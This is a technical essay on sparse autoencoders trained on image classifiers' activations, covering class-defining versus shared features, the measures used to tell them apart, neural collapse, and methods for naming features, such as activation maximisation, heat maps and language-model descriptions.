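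The two-sided feature responds to every golf ball, but its positive and negative values cancel in the mean. Flovik regards this as an advantage because it filters out features whose sign is inconsistent. That makes sense if the aim is to find features that characterise a class as a whole. A feature that is positive for golf balls on grass and negative for golf balls in someone's hand separates two kinds of golf ball image, so it would define the class poorly. The feature is still related to golf balls, though, and averaging the absolute values or treating the positive and negative sides as two features would show this.

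Signed codes also cause problems for the other two measures. The shares in the entropy formula can't be negative. SALVE's codes need a cut-off to decide when a feature counts as firing, and PMI would depend on that cut-off.

The rare feature causes the opposite problem. Its class mean of 0.3 correctly ranks it low, but its entropy and PMI are the same as those of a feature that fires on all 100 chain saws and nothing else. Both measures reflect only that every firing came from one class, which can easily happen with only three firings.

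*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies a classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft, using an SAE that processes 49 patches per photograph. Sharma calculated entropy from each feature's 50 strongest patches and selected eight features for closer study. Three had an entropy of 0, one each for the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 and the Dash 8. But 50 patches could come from as few as two photographs, so an entropy of 0 doesn't show that the 747 feature responds to Boeing 747s in general.

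Stępień and colleagues listed each feature's highest-PMI classes on ImageNet's training images, then made the same list from the validation images. On average, 68% of the classes on the first list were also on the second for a standard L1 SAE, but only 18% were for a TopK SAE. More than half of the TopK SAE's features didn't fire on any validation image, so features that rarely fire probably explain much of the mismatch.

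High entropy is ambiguous too, because it can mean a shared concept or noise. Lim and colleagues therefore also record how often each feature fires and its average strength when it does. Many high-entropy features that fired rarely and weakly had no recognisable meaning. Among features that fired often and strongly, those with low entropy tended to indicate a specific class, and those with high entropy a style that several classes shared.

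### Hits and false alarms

A class-defining feature must respond consistently to one class and respond little to the others. These are separate requirements, so it helps to measure each one. Recall is the fraction of the class's photographs on which the feature fires, and precision is the fraction of all its firings that come from the class.

| Feature and class | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
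| Church feature, churches | 90% | 90% |
| Tower feature, churches | 40% | 40% |
| Constant feature, churches | 100% | 25% |
| Rare feature, chain saws | 3% | 100% |

Only the church feature does well on both. Stępień and colleagues reach a similar result using PMI. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the best way to assign classes to features is to give each feature its own PMI cut-off, which is lower for features that fire often. If we rearrange their formula, this is the same as using one cut-off on recall, P(fires | class), for all features. With a cut-off of 30%, the church feature would be assigned one class, the tower feature two, the constant feature four and the rare feature none.

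Gale and colleagues recommend measures of this kind because a neuron's strongest images can be misleading. For one of their neurons, 59 of the 60 strongest images showed Monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the data, and 72 of the Monarch images didn't activate the neuron at all. A lower activation threshold would include more butterflies, but more than 99% of the images above the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms showed something else.

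That last figure sounds worse than it is, because Monarch butterflies made up less than 0.2% of the images. Suppose the church feature from the example were tested on 1,000 classes instead of four, with 100 photographs in each, and still fired on 90 churches and 3 photographs from every other class. Its precision would be about 3%, because it would also fire on 2,997 photographs from other classes. Its entropy would be 6.84 nats, just below the maximum of 6.91, even though it would fire on each class about as often as before.

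Lim and colleagues avoid this by calculating entropy only from the images that activate a feature most strongly, so that occasional weak responses don't dominate the result. The drawback, as the butterfly neuron illustrates, is that these images may reveal little about how the feature responds to the rest.

### A matter of degree

None of these measures has a natural cut-off between class-defining and shared features, so the researcher has to choose one. The church feature in the example gets 10% of its activation from other classes, and a feature that got 20% or 30% would be harder to classify.

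A feature's entropy also depends on the list of labels. If we split the churches evenly into chapels and cathedrals, the church feature's entropy rises from 0.43 (maximum 1.39) to 1.06 (maximum 1.61), and the feature looks shared. If we merge churches and petrol pumps into one class of buildings, the tower feature's entropy falls from 1.19 (maximum 1.39) to 0.64 (maximum 1.10), and the feature looks more like a class-defining one.

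*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) compares two features that are both shared under the study's labels. Feature 511 responds to several gull-like classes, and feature 3067 responds to something about the head and throat that occurs in a more varied set of classes. If all gulls had a single label, feature 511 might well define a class, while feature 3067 would probably still be shared.

To separate such cases, Lim and colleagues add a second measure, the label standard deviation, which relies on ImageNet's labels following a hierarchy of word meanings. A dog feature may fire for many breeds, which gives it high entropy, but the breeds' labels lie close together, so their standard deviation is low. A feature for the colour blue can fire for otherwise unrelated objects, in which case both measures are high.

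### What SALVE's class means show

Flovik calculated every feature's class-conditional mean for each class and plotted the results as a map. For the ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, the map is mostly faint, with one strong feature for nearly every class. The vision transformer gave a similar map, so the pattern doesn't depend on ResNet-18's convolutional design. Weaker features in the ResNet-18 map often represented finer details that several classes share, such as the tower.

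On CIFAR-100, where the features overlapped more, Latent 4 responded strongly to the baby class, but also to boy and girl. Latent 19 responded mainly to aquarium fish. This difference is partly due to the label list, since a single label for children would have made Latent 4 look class-defining.

SALVE's linear encoder limits what the maps can show. A photograph with activation vector x has the code Ex + p, so the average code of a class is Ex̄ + p, where x̄ is the average activation vector of that class. The Imagenette map therefore depends on only ten average vectors. It shows that the SAE describes the average church mainly with one feature, but individual churches could vary widely around that average without changing the map. With a ReLU encoder, averaging the codes wouldn't give the same result as encoding the average, because ReLU cuts off negative values before the averaging.

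Flovik leaves formal measures of feature separation to future work. Given a cut-off for firing, recall and precision would be easy to add for each dominant feature. They would show whether the church feature responds to nearly all churches or very strongly to some of them.

### Activity for a class is not the same as use by the classifier

All of these measures compare a feature's activations with the labels, not with the classifier's output. In the penultimate layer, a feature's effect on a class's logit also depends on w·d, the dot product of the class's weights and the feature's direction. Over the photographs of a class, the feature adds an average of μ(w·d) to that class's logit, where μ is its mean activation on those photographs. A feature with a mean of 9.0 for churches adds nothing to the church logit if w·d is zero. If w·d is the same for every class, the feature changes all the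 logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Sharma's aircraft features show that a feature can look class-specific without being necessary for the classifier's prediction. Three of the eight features studied had an entropy of 0, the most class-specific score possible. Yet setting any one of the eight to zero across the whole photograph never changed a prediction in the 50 cases tested for each, and the logit of the correct class fell by only 0.098 on average. The image regions where the features fired did matter, since blurring a feature's strongest patch and its neighbours changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for random regions of the same kind. Sharma's explanation is that the classifier spreads its evidence over several features, so the others can make up for the loss of one.

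Similarly, in language models, features with a clear description can have weak or unexpected effects on the output, as Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. But the features most active for a class do seem to matter as a group. When Lim and colleagues removed the features that fired most often for each class, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped sharply, whereas removing random features made little difference until many were removed. A feature's activity for a class is therefore a reasonable way to choose which features to test, though it can't replace the test.

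## Why do some features cover a whole class while others are shared?

Class-defining features probably result mainly from the classifier, because training on labels pulls the activation vectors of all photographs in a class towards the same vector. The SAE's sparsity penalty, encoder and number of features also affect whether a detail such as a tower gets its own shared feature.

### Neural collapse

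Training usually continues after a network classifies all its training photographs correctly, because the loss can still fall as the correct scores pull further ahead. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in three kinds of network on seven image data sets, including ImageNet. They found four tendencies in the last layers, which they called neural collapse:

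- The activation vectors of each class gather at their average, the class centre.
- Once the average of all the class centres is subtracted, the centres have equal lengths, and the angle between any two of them is the same and as large as possible.
- The final layer's weights for a class point in the same direction as that class's centre.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose centre is nearest.

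The angle follows from a short calculation. Let u₁, …, u_C be the class centres after subtraction, scaled to length 1. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. That squared length is also C, from multiplying each vector by itself, plus C(C − 1)s, where s is the cosine between any two different vectors. Therefore

s = −1/(C − 1)

With two classes, the centres point in opposite directions, so one signed feature could cover both. With three, the centres are 120 degrees apart. With ten, the cosine between any two centres is −1/9, which is an angle of about 96 degrees, so they are nearly perpendicular.

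Before the average is subtracted, the centres may be exactly perpendicular. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves this for two-layer networks trained on data whose classes are easy to separate. Subtracting the average from perpendicular vectors of equal length gives the angles above. In these networks, the vectors of a class end up pointing in the same direction but can differ in length.

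If Flovik's ten-class network had collapsed completely, its 512 neurons would produce only ten different activation vectors. An SAE with ten features could then rebuild any photograph's activation vector from a single active feature, with one decoder column for each class. It would have nothing else to learn, because a church with a tower would have the same activation vector as a church without one, and no two classes would be more alike than any other two.

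Real networks only approach this state. Papyan and colleagues trained theirs for 300 or 350 passes through the data, whereas Flovik fine-tuned for ten and didn't report any measure of collapse. The collapse seems to have been incomplete, because the tower feature responds more to column-shaped petrol pumps than to other pumps.

Clean class structure doesn't require collapse either. *The Sign Code* (2026) describes networks trained for 80 passes to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. In most of them, the scatter within classes was still larger than the scatter between classes, and the cosine between the final layer's weights and the class centres was below 0.4 instead of near 1. Yet in networks that were wide and deep enough, the signs of the activations were already enough to separate the classes well. We would therefore expect a collapsed network to have one dominant feature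 per class, as in SALVE, but this pattern could also appear well before collapse.

### What survives within a class

Shared features need some variation within each class. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether any remains. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They trained a ResNet-18 using only the five merged labels. By the usual measures, the network's representations collapsed into five clusters.

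Each cluster still had two visible parts, which matched the original classes. To measure how well they matched, the researchers reduced the activation vectors of each merged class to two dimensions, split them into two groups automatically, and used the groups as new labels. A linear classifier trained on the activations with these ten labels achieved over 93% accuracy on test photographs. If collapse had erased the difference between airplanes and dogs, the classifier would have scored about 50% on them by guessing. The researchers specified two groups per merged class and then chose the best match between groups and original classes, but neither choice could produce groups that weren't already in the activations.

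The separation persisted after 1,000 passes. It also appeared in DenseNet, another network design, but not in VGG, and it was stronger with some training settings than with others.

A church with a tower looks much more like a church without one than an airplane looks like a dog. Yang and colleagues tested a harder case with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are officially divided into 20 groups of related classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on the group labels only. Within the groups, crabs and lobsters stayed mixed together, as did bicycles and motorcycles, but buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from the two-wheelers. When the researchers grouped the classes at random instead, the original classes separated much better. A network therefore seems to keep large visual differences within a label and lose many small ones. Towers are a conspicuous part of a building, but nobody has measured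 whether a network trained only to recognize churches keeps the difference between those with towers and those without.

These experiments show that a class can keep several parts, but a shared feature also requires similarity between classes. In a reverse experiment that is more relevant to this similarity, the researchers split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two halves, gave the halves different labels, and trained a network on all 20 classes. The activations formed ten clusters early in training and 20 by the end, but the two halves of an original class were still closer to each other than to the rest. The network kept some of the similarity between the photographs even though the labels treated all 20 classes as equally different. Similarity between church towers and tower-shaped pumps could survive in the same way, though it covers only part of each photograph and is presumably fainter.

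This would also explain why the shared features in SALVE's class-mean maps are weaker than the class-defining ones. In a partly collapsed layer, differences between classes are large and differences within a class are small. The L1 penalty removes small amounts first, so a shared detail can disappear at a penalty weight that leaves the class features almost intact.

### Earlier layers

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) measured collapse layer by layer in three networks, including a ResNet-18, on five data sets. Images of the same class moved closer together mostly in the shallower layers, and then the scatter within classes levelled off. The class centres kept moving apart through to the last layer. On simple data such as handwritten digits, choosing the nearest class centre in an early layer already gave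 the same answer as the whole network. On CIFAR-100 this was true only in the final layers, and the scatter within classes didn't clearly decrease during training.

Class centres are closer together in earlier layers, so an SAE trained there should find fewer features that define one class and more that several classes share. This is an inference, since Flovik studied only the last layer before the classifier.

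The best layer-by-layer evidence from SAEs comes from a different kind of network, DINOv2, a 40-layer model that learned from images without class labels. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on each layer. To see whether a feature that responds to several ImageNet classes represents a broader category, they found the smallest category in the WordNet hierarchy that contains all those classes. The feature's coverage is the fraction of the category's ImageNet classes that activate it. A feature that responds to every whale class and nothing else has a coverage of 1.

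At layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many dissimilar ones. Coherent groups became more common in later layers, and layer 36 had 90 features that responded to several classes with a coverage of exactly 1, including ones for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. This doesn't contradict the prediction for Flovik's network, because DINOv2 was trained without labels, which would pull each class to a single point, and because coverage is high only for groups that match a WordNet category. A feature for churches and petrol pumps would score close to zero, since the smallest category containing both is "artefact", which has hundreds of ImageNet classes. Many of the features with "dissimilar" classes at layer 24 could therefore represent a shared shape or texture.

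### Why the L1 penalty favours merging

The classifier determines which differences exist in the activations, but the SAE can still split them into features in several ways. Let c, t and p be three perpendicular vectors of length 1, for church, tower and petrol pump. A church with a tower has the activation vector c + t.

An SAE with separate church and tower features gives this photograph the entries 1 and 1, so its L1 cost is 2. An SAE could instead have one merged feature for "church with tower". The decoder column has to have length 1, so it is (c + t)/√2, and its entry is √2, or about 1.41. Both versions rebuild the photograph exactly, but the merged one is cheaper. The saving grows with the number of details:

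| Details besides the class | L1 cost with separate features | L1 cost with one merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

No set of features can do better than the right-hand column. When all decoder columns have length 1, the entries needed to rebuild a vector always add up to at least the length of that vector, just as a route with turns is never shorter than the straight line. A merged feature reaches this minimum because it points in the same direction as the vector. TopK training similarly favors merging, because a merged feature takes one of the K places instead of two.

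With unlimited features, the L1 penalty would therefore favour a separate feature for every combination of class and details. For example, churches with towers and pumps with towers would each have their own feature, and there would be no shared tower feature.

When the number of features is limited, however, sharing can work better. Suppose each of C classes can appear with any combination of m optional details. Sharing needs one feature for each class and one for each detail, or C + m. Full splitting needs one for each combination of class and details, or C × 2^m. With ten classes and three details, that is 13 features against 80. An SAE with 13 shared features can reconstruct all 80 kinds of photograph exactly, whereas 13 features for single combinations would cover only 13 kinds. If each detail appears in half the photographs, the average L1 penalty before weighting is 2.5 with sharing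 and about 1.55 with full splitting. At a small penalty weight, this difference matters much less than the reconstruction error on the other 67 kinds.

| Features available (10 classes, 3 details) | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Several classes have to share features |
| 10 | One feature per class, and the details are lost |
| 13 | One feature per class and one shared feature per detail |
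| 80 | One feature for every combination |

The second row assumes that the classes differ more than the details do, as they would in a partly collapsed network. The table is deduced from an idealised example, and no study has checked the whole sequence. The calculations above also assume that the decoder columns have a fixed length. Flovik didn't fix it, so the table fits SALVE only loosely.

### What a linear encoder rules out

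SALVE's encoder has no ReLU, so it cannot produce the last row of the table however many features it has. The code of an activation vector x is Ex plus a constant. Adding a tower to a church changes the code by

E(c + t) − Ec = Et

and adding a tower to a petrol pump changes it by E(p + t) − Ep, which is also Et. The encoder has to register the tower in the same way in both classes.

A feature for church towers alone would need an entry of 1 for churches with towers and 0 for everything else. A tower would then have to raise the entry by 1 for churches and by 0 for pumps, which a linear encoder cannot do but a ReLU encoder can. With the row c + t and a constant of −1, the entry before ReLU is 1 for a church with a tower, 0 for a plain church or a pump with a tower, and −1 for a plain pump. ReLU then changes the −1 to 0.

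If the classifier uses one tower direction for both classes, SALVE's SAE can't split it by class. If the classifier has two different directions, one for church towers and one for column-shaped pumps, a linear SAE could find two features. Flovik's shared tower feature suggests that the classifier represents towers and pumps at least partly alike. A more direct test would be to erase the tower shape from photographs of both classes and compare how the codes change. The SAE can't create a difference between the classes, so any difference would have to come from the classifier or from how the erasing changed the photographs.

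A linear encoder can still produce an impure tower feature. Suppose three quarters of the photographs with towers show churches and the rest show petrol pumps. The SAE could then lower its average L1 cost by tilting the tower column 30 degrees towards the church column:

| Photograph | Entries with perpendicular columns (church, tower, pump) | L1 cost | Entries with a tilted tower column | L1 cost |
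|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Church with a tower | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0.42, 1.15, 0) | 1.58 |
| Petrol pump | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Petrol pump with a tower | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | (−0.58, 1.15, 1) | 2.73 |

Both versions rebuild every photograph exactly. For photographs with towers, the average sparsity penalty falls from 2 to about 1.87, because the tilted column already contains some of the church direction and most towers belong to churches. Pump photographs with towers have a higher penalty, because they need a negative church entry to cancel that direction. If towers were equally common in the two classes, tilting would raise the average penalty to 2.15.

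A shared feature should therefore be purest when its detail is spread evenly over the classes. In Imagenette, churches with towers are presumably far more common than petrol pumps with tower-like shapes, so Flovik's tower feature may well include some of the church direction. Comparing the decoder columns of the tower and church features would be a simple check, but Flovik doesn't report this comparison.

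### Feature splitting and absorption

Research on language models has found similar effects, called feature splitting and feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines both by the inputs that activate each feature. In feature splitting, several specific features in a larger SAE, with little overlap between them, cover roughly the same inputs as one broad feature in a smaller SAE. In absorption, which Matryoshka SAEs are meant to counter, a more specific feature activates in place of a broad one. Zhang and colleagues explain that absorption occurs because training penalizes activating both features at once, which is also why it favors one feature for "church with tower" over two.

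They also re-examined Chanin and colleagues' test of whether an SAE has a feature for each first letter of a word, using SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, the best feature for the letter s missed 682 word pieces that begin with s. A feature for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of those pieces.

The account above predicts that absorption should weaken when more features can be active at once, and it did. When the specific feature fired, the probability that the broad one also fired rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99 as the average number of active features grew. In TopK SAEs, the broad feature usually had a positive value before the top-k selection, but other features had higher values.

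The "st" feature wasn't strictly a special case of the broad feature, however, because it also responded to the fragment "estanding", which doesn't begin with s. Nearly all the features that took over inputs were like this, and on average about half of the word pieces that activated them began with a different letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can occur when two of the model's own concepts overlap, even if they don't form a hierarchy.

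If the same thing happens in image classifiers, it could blur the line between class-defining and shared features. Suppose an SAE with a ReLU encoder learns a "church with tower" feature alongside its church and tower features. The church feature may then stop activating on churches with towers. It would still respond almost only to churches, but it would miss many of them. The tower feature would also stop activating on those churches and respond mostly to petrol pumps, so a shared feature could come to look like a class-defining feature for pumps. This is an inference from the language-model results.

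A linear encoder can't switch a feature off in this way, but the tilted tower column has a similar but weaker effect. The church entry falls from 1 to 0.42 when a tower is present, even though the amount of church in the photograph is the same.

### Does one feature per class depend on the labels?

Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on the ten Imagenette classes, which allows a rough comparison with SALVE. They used activations from DINOv3, which, like its predecessor DINOv2, learned without class labels. To score how well a feature picks out a class, they used F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. They also scored groups of features, counting a group as active only when all its members fired.

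In one ReLU SAE, the best single feature for tench, a kind of fish, had an F1 of 0.446, while a group of five features reached 0.768. Tench was the class that a linear classifier could separate most easily from the others, so the low single-feature score isn't due to the class being unusually hard to identify. At a similar level of sparsity, wider ReLU SAEs tended to need fewer features per class, as we would expect if larger SAEs split broad features into more specific ones.

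This seems to support the view that class labels produce the one-feature-per-class pattern in SALVE. But the comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues' SAEs processed patches as well as whole images and had a different encoder, and because F1 is a stricter test than a high average activation. Labels also aren't always necessary. The researchers tested 15 concepts (the ten Imagenette classes and five levels of star rating from restaurant and shop reviews), and for 12 of them a single TopK feature gave the best result from any SAE.

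### More classes or too few features?

Flovik attributes the greater overlap between classes on CIFAR-100 to the more varied data and the limits of a simple linear SAE. In support of the second reason, Flovik edited the classifier in two different ways using the same SAE feature and got nearly identical results, which makes it unlikely that the editing method was the problem. But both edits also used the same classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the overlap came from the SAE or was already in the activations.

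The classifier may also be part of the reason. It was only about 80% accurate on CIFAR-100, but nearly perfect on Imagenette's golf balls. Parker and colleagues' networks also failed to collapse clearly on CIFAR-100. Papyan and colleagues did find collapse on that data set, but they trained their networks for much longer than Flovik did. If the classifier keeps photographs of babies, boys and girls close together, even a better SAE might learn one feature that responds to all three.

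The number of SAE features could matter as well. Flovik doesn't state this number, but didn't increase it for the 100 classes. If the classes were fully collapsed, their 100 centres would span 99 dimensions, so an SAE with fewer than 99 features couldn't rebuild them all exactly. Most of its features would have to serve several classes, however well the classifier separated the classes.

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, found a similar contrast with a different method. They trained a ResNet-18 together with a small set of concepts, each a single number, instead of training an SAE on a finished classifier. One network learned to rebuild the image from these numbers, and another learned to predict the class from them. Each concept corresponded to one class on CIFAR-10, but classes shared concepts on ImageNet.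 For example, one concept responded to tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat, and another to wolves and dogs.

Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to the data, since many ImageNet classes have attributes in common and few CIFAR-10 classes do. But they used ten concepts for CIFAR-10's ten classes and only 100 for ImageNet's 1,000, so ImageNet classes had to share concepts. The concepts alone still predicted the ImageNet class with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for the full network, so the concepts must have worked largely in combination.

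The CIFAR-10 result is ambiguous for the same reason. Some classes do share attributes, such as wheels for cars and trucks or fur for cats and dogs. But there were exactly ten concepts for ten classes, so once each class had its own concept, none was left for wheels or fur. This matches the second row of the table above, where the details are lost.

A shortage of features can't be the only cause of sharing, because shared features also appear when an SAE has many more features than there are classes. Olson and colleagues' SAEs had 12,288 features per layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, yet some features still covered all whales or all warships. This is compatible with the argument that full splitting takes too many features, since a separate feature for each class with every combination of just four optional details would already require 16,000. But we would also expect shared features if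 the network represents different kinds of whale similarly. Separating these explanations would require varying the number of classes and the number of features independently, which neither Flovik nor Sarkar and colleagues did.

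## How does one find out what a feature stands for?

Class averages show which classes of photograph activate a feature most, but not what it responds to in them. A feature that responds strongly to photographs of golf balls might be detecting white spheres, dimples or mown grass. To find out, researchers look at the photographs that activate the feature most, synthesise an image that activates it even more, draw heat maps of where in an image it responds, or have another model suggest a name for it.

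### The strongest photographs

The quickest check is to run photographs through the classifier and the SAE, sort them by the feature's activation, and look for something the top few have in common. Flovik used this check to support the name "Tower Feature".

The photographs that activate a feature most strongly usually have several things in common, though. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for the feature that best matched the label "sports ball" in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. The four photographs that activated this feature most strongly all had to do with tennis, but only two clearly showed a ball, so it probably responds to tennis scenes. It is similarly unclear what the tower feature responds to, because church towers and column-shaped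 pumps are tall and narrow and also tend to stand outdoors against the sky. The top photographs alone can't show which of these matters.

The top few photographs also leave out most of a feature's activity, as with Gale and colleagues' butterfly neuron. A name based on those photographs describes only the strong activations and may not fit the many weak ones that SALVE's linear encoder produces.

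### Synthesised images

Activation maximisation doesn't depend on which photographs happen to be in the collection. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the feature's activation. Flovik looks for the image I that maximises

φ(I) − λ₂‖I‖² − λ_TV TV(I)

where φ(I) is the feature's activation, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and TV(I) is the total variation. For each pixel and colour, let d be the difference from the pixel below and r the difference from the pixel to the right. The total variation is then the sum of √(d² + r²).

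Without penalties, the search can end in a speckled pattern that activates the feature strongly but has no recognizable content. The first penalty, on ‖I‖², limits extreme pixel values, and the second, on total variation, favours smooth areas with few edges. For example, if a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels has eight pixels at 1 and eight at 0, ‖I‖² is 8 however they are arranged. The total variation is 12.7 if they form a chessboard, but only 3 if the left half is 0 and the right half is 1.

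Before each step, the program also pads the image, shifts it by a few pixels, rescales it, rotates it slightly and crops it back to 224 × 224 pixels. A pattern that works only at one exact position therefore gains little. The program then computes the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel and changes the pixel values by a small step in that direction. For the golf ball feature, circular shapes emerged from the noise first, followed by objects with the texture of a golf ball.

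*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this search generally finds only a local maximum. A different starting image can lead to a different result, and if a feature responds to both church towers and pumps, the search might show only one of them. The smoothness penalty probably makes fine textures harder to find than large shapes. For a SALVE feature that is negative for its class, the search would have to minimise φ, because maximising it would show what drives the feature in the opposite direction.

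### Heat maps

A heat map shows where in a photograph a feature responds. Flovik's method for making these maps, Grad-FAM, slightly modifies Grad-CAM, a standard method for finding the regions that raise a class's score.

Grad-CAM uses the maps F₁, F₂, … that one layer of the network produces. It works out how much the class score y would change if each map rose slightly at each place, and averages this over the places:

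βₖ = average over places of ∂y/∂Fₖ

heat map = ReLU(β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + …)

Grad-FAM replaces the class score with the feature's activation φ, and ReLU with an absolute value:

βₖ = average over places of ∂φ/∂Fₖ

heat map = |β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + …|

To compute these gradients, the program passes the photograph through the classifier and directly into the SAE's encoder, then works backwards from the chosen entry of the code.

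In ResNet-18, the result is especially simple if the maps are the 512 that the network averages into the activation vector. Let e₁, e₂, … be the feature's encoder row and P the number of places in each map. Raising map k by one unit at one place raises its average by 1/P and therefore raises φ by eₖ/P, so βₖ = eₖ/P. Before the absolute value, the heat at each place is

(e₁F₁ + e₂F₂ + …)/P

The map's values over all places add up to φ minus the encoder's constant, so the map divides the feature's activation exactly among the regions of the photograph. For earlier layers, the division would only be approximate.

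The absolute value is there because SALVE's features can be negative. Suppose four regions of a golf photograph contribute the following amounts to a feature:

| | Ball | Club | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| With ReLU | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With absolute value | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution, feature's sign flipped | −3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| With ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
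| With absolute value | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The sign of a SALVE feature is arbitrary, but with ReLU, flipping it would make the heat map highlight the grass instead of the ball and club. Taking the absolute value gives the same map for both signs, but it makes the grass look like part of what the feature responds to, even though the grass moves the activation in the opposite direction. Using different colours for positive and negative contributions would avoid this.

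A vision transformer produces a class token and one vector, or token, for each patch instead of maps. For ViT-B/16, Flovik drops the class token and arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid. This restores the layout of the image because the tokens keep the row-by-row order of the patches. Each of the tokens' 768 dimensions then gives one map. The tokens have to come from before the last exchange of information between the patch tokens and the class token. After that point, changes to a patch token can't affect the SAE's input, so the gradients would all be zero.

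### The golf ball photograph

Flovik drew heat maps of the four strongest features for one photograph of a golf ball. The top feature covered the whole ball, the next responded to its surface texture, and the other two highlighted different parts of the golf club. For another picture, of a church and a golf ball, the classifier predicted "church" and Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the tower. Grad-FAM separated three features, one on the church building, one on the golf ball and one on the tower. These feature maps show that the network had also registered the ball, which a map for the predicted class would not reveal.

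But heat maps show only where a feature responds, not what it responds to there. The top two features in the golf ball photograph both respond on the ball, so calling one "golf ball" and the other "surface texture" is an interpretation. The synthesised image for the "golf ball" feature, which is supposed to detect the whole ball, also has the dimpled texture, so dimples may be a large part of what that feature detects. Heat maps are also coarse, because ResNet-18's last maps have only 7 × 7 positions for a photograph of this size, and each position can draw on a wide area around it.

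The same name can therefore fit a class feature and a part feature equally well. In Imagenette, golf balls are presumably the only things with dimples, so a dimple detector and a golf ball detector would have much the same class averages, top photographs and heat maps. A photograph of a smooth white ball or a dimpled cube would distinguish the two detectors, but the data set is unlikely to contain either.

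### Names from a list of words

An SAE can have thousands of features, too many for people to inspect one by one. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) named them automatically for CLIP, which places pictures and text in the same space. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP's image vectors and used CLIP's text network to turn the 20,000 most common English words into vectors. They then gave each feature the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the feature's decoder column. If a feature stands for "striped", its column should point in roughly the same direction as CLIP's vector for that word.

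The researchers showed 22 people the top twelve photographs for each of 15 SAE features and 9 of CLIP's own neurons. The respondents found the features more consistent than the neurons, and the features' names more accurate. Features whose columns were far from any word were less consistent, so a low cosine similarity is some warning of a bad name. The sample was small, however.

The method always returns a word, even when the list has no good one. It named two features "bridge". When "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" were added to the list, each feature got the correct one. When "bridge" was removed instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. Rao and colleagues also found no very fine concepts, such as the body parts of birds. They attribute this to the size and nature of the SAE's training data.

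*Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a model whose features respond to text as well as images, so a user can feed in a vocabulary of 98,619 words and see which ones activate a feature most. Neither approach works directly on Flovik's ResNet-18, because that network has no text encoder to map words into its 512-dimensional space.

### Names from a language model

A model that takes images and writes text can describe a feature's top photographs without a fixed word list. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) tested this on SAE features from the image networks of two such models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They gave the model each feature's top five photographs, either with heat maps or with the inactive patches masked out. Alternatively, they gave it a blank white image, added the feature's decoder column to the image network's activations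 at every position, and asked it what the image showed.

The researchers scored each description by having an image generator draw pictures from it, then comparing how strongly these pictures and random photographs activated the feature. For Gemma 3, the generated picture activated the feature more strongly in 79% of comparisons when the description came from photographs with heat maps, 68% when it came from the blank image, and 84% when the researchers combined the two methods. Chance would give 50%.

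The blank image was better at avoiding descriptions that name an animal when the feature responds to the background. Among the 300 features on which the two methods differed most, descriptions based on heat maps made this mistake for 125. For instance, one described a feature for thin branches with berries as a bird on a branch. Masking reduced the number to about 20, and the blank image reduced it to zero. These 300 features were the worst cases, so the error rate over all features would be lower.

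Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, describe a similar problem. When a method compares a feature with whole photographs, a feature for licence plates may get the name "car". They compared features with words patch by patch instead. In a survey of 32 people covering 15 features on which the two methods disagreed, the patch-based names did better. Naming features from whole photographs can make a part feature look like a class feature.

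Masking removes context that can help identify an object. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, tested an earlier method that blacks out inactive patches before a language model names the feature. Only 15% of its names matched their own photographs better than every other name did. When the language model also received a question and answer about each photograph, the figure rose to 45%. Some of the improvement probably arose because this version produced only about 600 names that applied to images, compared with 1,391 for the earlier method, so each name was compared with fewer others.

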